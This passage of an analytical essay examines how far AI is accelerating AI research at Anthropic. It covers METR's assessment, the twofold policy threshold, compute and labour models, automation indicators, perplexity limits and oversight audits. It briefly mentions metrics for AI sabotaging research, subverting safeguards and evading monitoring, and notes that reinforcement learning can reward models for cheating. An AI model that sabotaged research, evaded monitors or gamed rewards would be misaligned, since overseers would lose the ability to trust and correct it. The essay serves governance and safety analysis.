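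It is also unclear why Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. If better algorithms were the reason, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic used unusually little compute to train it. dprkay therefore finds it hard not to assume some jump in training compute. METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster than before seems to count against this, but it may refer only to the overall trend rather than the difference between these two models. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing each model's training compute alongside its AECI score.

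### Why METR credits AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The remaining possible causes are AI, hiring, more experiment compute, and anything that made progress easier, such as new uses of reinforcement learning. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are largely redacted.

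The published interviews don't establish how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on its share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is direct evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic does research, but it doesn't show how much the extra experiments improved the models. Another researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor. dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quoted, and noted that one researcher favored a non-AI factor whose description Anthropic had redacted.

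As *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out, METR also thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025, which makes the 80% harder to assess. The main analysis fits one steady slope from October 2025 onwards. If AI contributed little at the start of that period and most of the acceleration by the end, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for example, reinforcement learning gave a large but temporary boost. But the pace may also have risen in stages, as dprkay suspects, to about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and to about twice the old rate only recently. There are too few models to tell which of these happened.

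### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between slightly less and slightly more than two matters because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The threshold is also met if AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that a large acceleration could come before full automation.

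The doubling has to meet two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that the trend is likely to lead to even more acceleration.

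Anthropic clarified in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was only preventing a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, with AI's growing help offset by growing difficulties elsewhere.

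Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa notes. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had less confidence in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

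METR's complaint is reasonable, because a gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Even so, 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and the public doesn't know which one. In its companion review, METR said only that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's findings imply the company has already crossed it. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

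Whether Cotra is right depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. Suppose the average was 15 points a year, the pace over the fastest three generations was 18, and the current pace is 28.5. The current pace is then 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained pace. METR warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 might be exaggerating the acceleration.

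It also depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means. If it means the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI, a doubled pace amounts to a factor of 2 only if AI caused the whole increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the factor would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. On this reading, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October, even if models were improving twice as fast as before.

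### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as more compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

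2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so with compute unchanged, the pace of algorithmic progress is the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times as much labour.

3. **From the first months to today.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. After several months, Cotra thinks, the uplift needed may be about ten.

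The first step comes from the policy's own example. If training compute still grows threefold in a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to raise the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so this is three years of algorithmic progress in one. If training compute accounts for a third of normal progress instead of half, as Greenblatt estimates, algorithms need to improve only 2.5 times as fast as normal.

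Invented numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose each normal year of algorithmic progress makes further progress 20% harder, and the usual growth in staff and chips makes up for this. At 2.5 times the normal pace, a year of research makes further progress 58% harder (1.2^2.5) instead of 20%. The company then needs 1.58 / 1.2, or 1.31, times as much research as its usual growth provides. If the whole increase has to come from labour, the square-root rule means the company needs about 1.73 times as much labour. The uplift needed therefore rises from 2.5², or 6.25, to about 10.8 by the end of the year.

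Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff had reported informally. This is weak confirmation, because METR treated those reports, which came from emoji votes in Slack polls, as very loose evidence, and because Cotra's estimate was uncertain enough to fit a wide range of answers.

The second step has the largest effect on the result. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift needed before the third step is 6.3 with Cotra's equal weights and 5.3 with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour. Greenblatt's alternative labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 give 3.7 and 21, respectively. These figures assume that the number of chips available for experiments grew no faster than before.

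### Chips that a company buys because of AI

Tadepalli disputes that assumption. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, each chip for testing ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but that doesn't rule it out for experiments.

Using Greenblatt's formula, suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds with K times as much experiment compute:

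pace of algorithmic progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour provides 55% of the increase and compute provides 45%. Tadepalli applies this division to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. AI's share falls to 44% (0.80 × 0.55), compute accounts for 36%, and the other 20% still comes from elsewhere.

The argument also changes Cotra's estimate of uplift. The table shows three ways to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which would double the overall pace if training compute accounts for a third of normal progress. The table leaves out the 20% from other causes and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

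| Experiment compute beyond its usual growth | Uplift needed | AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| No extra | 5.3× | 100% |
| 1.5× | 3.8× | 80% |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 55% |

The last row matches Kwa's central estimate of uplift from Anthropic's code, which was about 2.5. That uplift would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast without extra chips, but would double the pace if chips increased in proportion, so a doubled pace doesn't require a tenfold uplift. The match isn't strong evidence for Tadepalli, because Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's covers the year to October.

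METR and Tadepalli may also be imagining different worlds without AI. In the last row of the table, removing the AI but keeping the extra chips would reduce the pace from 2.5 to 2.5^0.45, or about 1.5. Removing both the AI and the chips that Anthropic bought because of it would reduce the pace to 1. Tadepalli makes the first comparison, which attributes only part of the increase to AI. The second attributes all of it to AI, because without AI the company would not have bought the extra chips. METR hasn't published enough of its reasoning to show which comparison it made, but Tadepalli's charitable interpretation is that it made the second.

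The second comparison is appropriate for asking how different Anthropic's progress would be if AI had never helped with research. The first is more useful for asking what AI labour adds to a given number of chips. It also shows that chips matter in their own right, since the pace would be about 1.7 with the AI but without the extra chips. Tadepalli takes this as a reason to favour regulations that restrict experiment compute.

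The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that it infers how many chips Anthropic should have bought rather than how many it did buy. Extra chips may become more expensive as the company buys more, or may have to come from paying customers, and either would lead it to buy fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share, leaving aside other causes, reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its experiment compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to react, since allocating chips is one of a leading laboratory's most important decisions.

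Public data can't settle this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic could therefore afford many more experiments, but the total also includes training and serving customers. Spending is also growing at a steady fourfold rate rather than accelerating, so it matters whether experiments received a growing share. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

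Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company wants to share with the public. To test Tadepalli's argument, Anthropic would need to report experiment compute separately from final training runs for each year since at least 2024. Tadepalli's correction would be unnecessary if experiment compute per researcher kept growing at its old rate after October 2025, but if it grew much faster, AI labour's direct contribution would be smaller than METR's 80% suggests.

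### Which links of the feedback loop the data support

People also disagree about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. He divides the feedback loop into three links.

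The first link is from better models to more research labour. Davidson considers this link much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in the useful work AI does. His conclusion depends on what METR thinks caused the acceleration. If hiring or temporary gains from reinforcement learning caused more of it than METR thinks, the rise in the index has produced less labour than Davidson assumes.

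The second link, from more labour to more research overall, could fail if researchers run out of chips for their experiments. Some economists think labour and compute can hardly replace each other. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strongest version of this view, though a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs.

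But Davidson's argument assumes that compute growth has not sped up, and Tadepalli disputes this for experiment compute. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in step with AI labour, research would have sped up even if it needed the two in fixed proportions. The speed-up would then not be evidence that labour can make up for scarce chips. METR's finding that it sees no bottleneck over the next year doesn't resolve this, because Anthropic might avoid a bottleneck by buying more chips.

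The third link is from more research to better models. Davidson thinks it is a little stronger than he used to think, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should have more confidence in this link, because something must explain why models are improving faster. That follows only if the numbers of people and chips were growing at their usual rates, since faster hiring or more experiment compute could explain the acceleration even if none of the three links is stronger than Davidson had thought.

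Davidson concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips. Even if it did not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society is not prepared for.

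## Combining indicators, and attaching rules to them

Outsiders can't determine how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI without knowing how much computing power its experiments use. That figure is part of one of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026, which they group by how a company would collect them.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on tests of AI R&D; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; attempts to get sabotage past a company's safeguards; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute efficiency |
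| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organisation | Headcount and the spread of researchers' performance; distribution of compute; capital share of R&D spending; permission lists |

The sabotage tests, misalignment tests, defects and incidents measure only how much human oversight the research needs or gets. For tracking how much of the work AI has taken over, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with headcount, compute use and capital share, because companies mostly have that data already. Time records would take more effort to collect.

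### Time, staff, chips and permissions

Time records would come from software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers spend less time writing code and analysing results, and more time instructing AI systems and reviewing their output, AI has probably taken over some of the work. But reviewing time depends on the quality of AI's output as well as the amount. If researchers spend ten hours a week checking AI's output, and a better model produces twice as much but each item needs half as much checking, they still spend ten hours although AI is doing twice the work. The software also doesn't record time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, so it misses much of the work of choosing ideas.

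A company's headcount should fall if a few researchers with AI can do what many used to do, but it can also fall because the company loses funding or changes strategy. It may also rise during automation, because AI makes each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job. The mix of staff might be more informative. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company laying off junior engineers while hiring research scientists may expect to automate the engineers' work soon. The falling share of junior employees on Anthropic's technical staff fits that pattern, but a preference for experienced recruits could also explain the decline.

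Compute use is the number of operations that go to training, experiments, evaluation, customers and internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. Suppose a company uses 5 units for internal inference and 50 for customers. If both figures double in a year, the company has probably just grown. If internal inference rises to 20 and customer use to 100, AI is probably doing more of the company's work. However, the ratio of internal inference to customer use also doubles if the company loses half its customers, and a more efficient model can do the same research with fewer operations, which would hide automation.

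The capital share is the part of the research budget that goes on computing power:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to compute. A company that spends $600 million on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%, meaning that 60% of its spending goes to compute. If compute becomes 50% more expensive and the company uses the same amount, the share rises to 69% without any change in the research. If competition for staff doubles their pay instead, the share falls to 46%, which could hide a good deal of automation. Larger training runs also raise the share, whether people or AI systems design them.

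A permission list records which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Compiling it takes little work, since a company that uses agents has to make these decisions anyway. However, practice can differ from the rules. An engineer who approves a hundred requests a day with one click each exercises little control, even if the list requires a person's approval for every action.

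Even accurate records may barely change when automation matters most. Suppose AI does 95% of research work almost instantly, people do the rest at their usual pace, and chips are never scarce. Research then goes 20 times as fast as it would without AI (1 / 0.05). Automating half of the remaining work raises AI's share by only 2.5 percentage points but doubles the pace to 40 times. The same increase from a share of 50% would raise the pace from 2 times to about 2.1. Chan and colleagues give the example of setting research direction, which could limit the pace of research until AI learns to do it.

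### What the CSET workshop would track

Toner and colleagues published their own list of indicators in January 2026, based on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. It has three categories: broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI R&D, and signs of automation inside companies. They marked the indicators that seemed especially feasible to collect and those that seemed especially valuable.

Among indicators inside companies, the workshop rated only measurements of the pace of AI R&D and researchers' impressions as both valuable and feasible. It rated the size and sophistication of the tasks that people delegate to AI as valuable only, and the gap between a company's best internal and public models as feasible only. It gave neither rating to spending and employment patterns, although these are close to what Chan and colleagues would have companies track first. The workshop seems right not to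 have rated them as valuable, because budgets and staff numbers respond to many things besides automation. Toner and colleagues add that AI could sideline employees well before a company changes whom it hires.

One suggested measure tracks more directly who chooses the research. It compares how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much goes to those designed mainly by people. Experiment compute is scarce, so a company that gives most of it to AI's ideas presumably trusts AI's judgement. This measure would also be hard to inflate for publicity, since the company would have to run worse experiments to do it.

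For benchmarks, they propose a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. There may be little evidence of progress on the top rung until shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs at the time, but TasteVal now covers part of the third.

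More data might not settle the argument about where automation is heading. Most workshop participants expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away contrary evidence. For instance, if AI takes over more tasks, people who expect a plateau can reply that those tasks were the easy ones.

### When two series disagree

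Combining indicators is often most useful when they conflict. Suppose a company's capital share rises from 60% to 69% in a year, which suggests automation, but its research staff grows by 10%, which suggests the opposite. If the company started with the budget above, and pay and other costs didn't change, its spending on compute must have risen by 60%, from $600 million to $960 million. The company might have paid more for the same chips, trained larger models, or had agents do more of its research.

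Dollar figures can't distinguish these explanations, but counts of operations can:

| Compute used (units) | Year before | Dearer chips | Larger training runs | More work by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 700 | 700 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Experiments | 200 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Internal agents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If the company reports the figures in the last column, neither more expensive chips nor larger training runs can be the main explanation. The company may have hired people to direct the agents, which would explain the rise in staff. The count of operations can rule out chip prices because higher prices don't increase it and, if anything, would lead a company to use fewer chips.

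The last column still doesn't show that the agents did anything useful. Checking that would take another kind of evidence, such as expert judgement of a random sample of their work.

### China's patent subsidies

A company has little reason to distort its capital share unless a reward or penalty depends on it. Patents are a well-studied precedent.

Shanghai began subsidising patent applications in 1999, and most Chinese provinces had similar schemes by 2007. Some helped with fees, and others paid a bonus for granted patents. Applications for invention patents in China grew from about 50,000 in 1999 to about 1.5 million in 2018. This growth doesn't show what effect the subsidies had, because Chinese research was also growing rapidly.

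To isolate the effect of subsidies, the economists Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright compared patent applications from Zhangjiagang, a city that made its subsidies more generous in 2006, with those from neighbouring cities in the same region. Their paper, *Patent subsidy and patent filing in China*, found that applications rose in Zhangjiagang relative to its neighbours, but largely because applicants spread their inventions over more applications with fewer claims in each. A claim is a numbered statement of what the patent protects. Someone who splits one application with ten claims into two with five each can collect two subsidies for the same invention.

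Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi studied the whole country in a 2015 article, *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* They matched patents to survey data on large and medium-sized companies and estimated that subsidies had raised patent counts by more than 30%. They judged patent quality by the wording of the claims, since a claim with more conditions usually protects less, and found signs that subsidies had encouraged narrower patents. Patent counts still correlated with companies' R&D spending and financial results, so they were still a useful indicator, though the subsidies had made them a worse one.

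An extra 30% is also small compared with a thirtyfold rise, so most of the growth must have had other causes. More invention was probably one, but Chinese companies could also use patents to help qualify for lower taxes. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and for granted patents by 2025.

If someone rewarded AI companies for the number of tasks their agents completed, the companies could split their work into smaller tasks to raise the count. Regulation would more likely give them an incentive to understate how much they have automated. If the rules became stricter as AI's share of merged code rose, a company could have its engineers make small edits to AI's changes and record themselves as the authors. The reported share would fall even though AI was doing as much of the work as before.

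### Limits based on perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal in which companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

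Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI calculates a model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to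 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over a limit on training compute because it accounts for more efficient training. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can build a better model without using more compute, but the better model will usually have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this argument but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

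Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it for limits.

One is that loss misses whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI:

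| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so such a limit would have missed most of the company's progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned of a similar problem with laws, since governments were basing rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to reasoning methods.

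Kaplan also objects that companies can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. For example, suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900, spread over 1,000 tokens, for an average of 0.90. If another model predicts the file equally well but divides it into 1,200 shorter tokens, its average is 0.75. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that made major advances in mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but a company could still leave some material out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels.

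The remaining objection is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, even those it gets by cheating.

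Ivanov's forum post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers moved from pretraining to later stages, as Kaplan expects.

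Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki hadn't proposed using loss alone. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure is important because perplexity, like compute efficiency, doesn't show whether people or AI did the research.

### Choosing a value at which to act

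OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed shared limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that neither said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make the same criticism of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, arguing that the metrics lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how their researchers use AI, but neither has said at what level those figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's twofold threshold applies to the pace of progress, not to these figures. Some researchers doubt that a good threshold is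 possible. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues describe, one researcher thought that a red line becomes less relevant to the danger of an intelligence explosion as it becomes more concrete.

Chan and colleagues agree that many of their metrics lag. Benchmarks give earlier warning but are an imprecise guide to what companies will automate. But a regulator can partly allow for a known delay. Suppose a company's use of compute for internal agents doubles every four months, and it publishes each quarterly average two months after the quarter ends. When published, the average describes use about three and a half months earlier, so actual use is already about 1.8 times the reported figure. A regulator that wanted to act at 100 units would have to act when the report showed 55, or sooner if growth was speeding up.

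The lack of an obvious threshold is a stronger objection to a rule that stops research than to one that triggers an inspection. Setting an inspection threshold too low wastes some time, but setting the wrong threshold for a ban either stops harmless work or permits dangerous work.

Bodkin and colleagues would test whether people still understand the research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. If a share f of all work would fail and the auditors choose n pieces at random, then:

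chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, and a 58% chance if it is 5%. Estimating the rate itself would take far more audits, because if four of the 17 failed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

These audits would give a company a clear point at which to stop, but auditors would still have to make the difficult judgement of what counts as adequate understanding, and companies would have a reason to argue for a lenient standard. The audits also measure the staff's understanding rather than automation, so a company could let AI do nearly all of its research and still pass, provided that its staff studied the results carefully. That would satisfy Bodkin and colleagues, but it might not satisfy someone worried about the speed of progress.

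### Who should report

Most of this data is available only to the companies, which have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate automation. Chan and colleagues add that companies could define their categories differently, so even honest reports wouldn't be comparable.

Some of the most useful figures are too commercially sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report confidentially to governments on compute use, capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI subverted research. Governments could then publish averages for the industry. But an average can hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 10% of the research at four companies and 60% at a fifth, the average is only 20%.

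Legal duties to report could also reduce what governments learn informally. At the CSET workshop, some participants with government experience said companies were fairly willing to share information with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements might give company lawyers more say over what to disclose, and that rules written for today's indicators could soon be out of date. They suggest voluntary partnerships and informal requests where these are enough. Where they aren't, the US government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to demand information.

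Outside evaluators can check what companies report. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting evaluators work inside the company, although METR's experience with redactions shows that having access doesn't guarantee evaluators can publish what they find. Researchers without access can estimate headcount and compute spending from public sources, but they can't see how a company divides its chips between experiments and agents.

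The law requires little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any such assessments. A company can do both without revealing how much of its research is automated. The EU requires some disclosure of training compute, but Toner and colleagues think its AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They found that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal the indicators on their list. The labs have agreed to develop safety standards under a White House accord, according to a post by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes.

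Employees could reveal what companies leave out. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and automating AI research isn't illegal. California's act goes further by specifically protecting employees of frontier AI companies.
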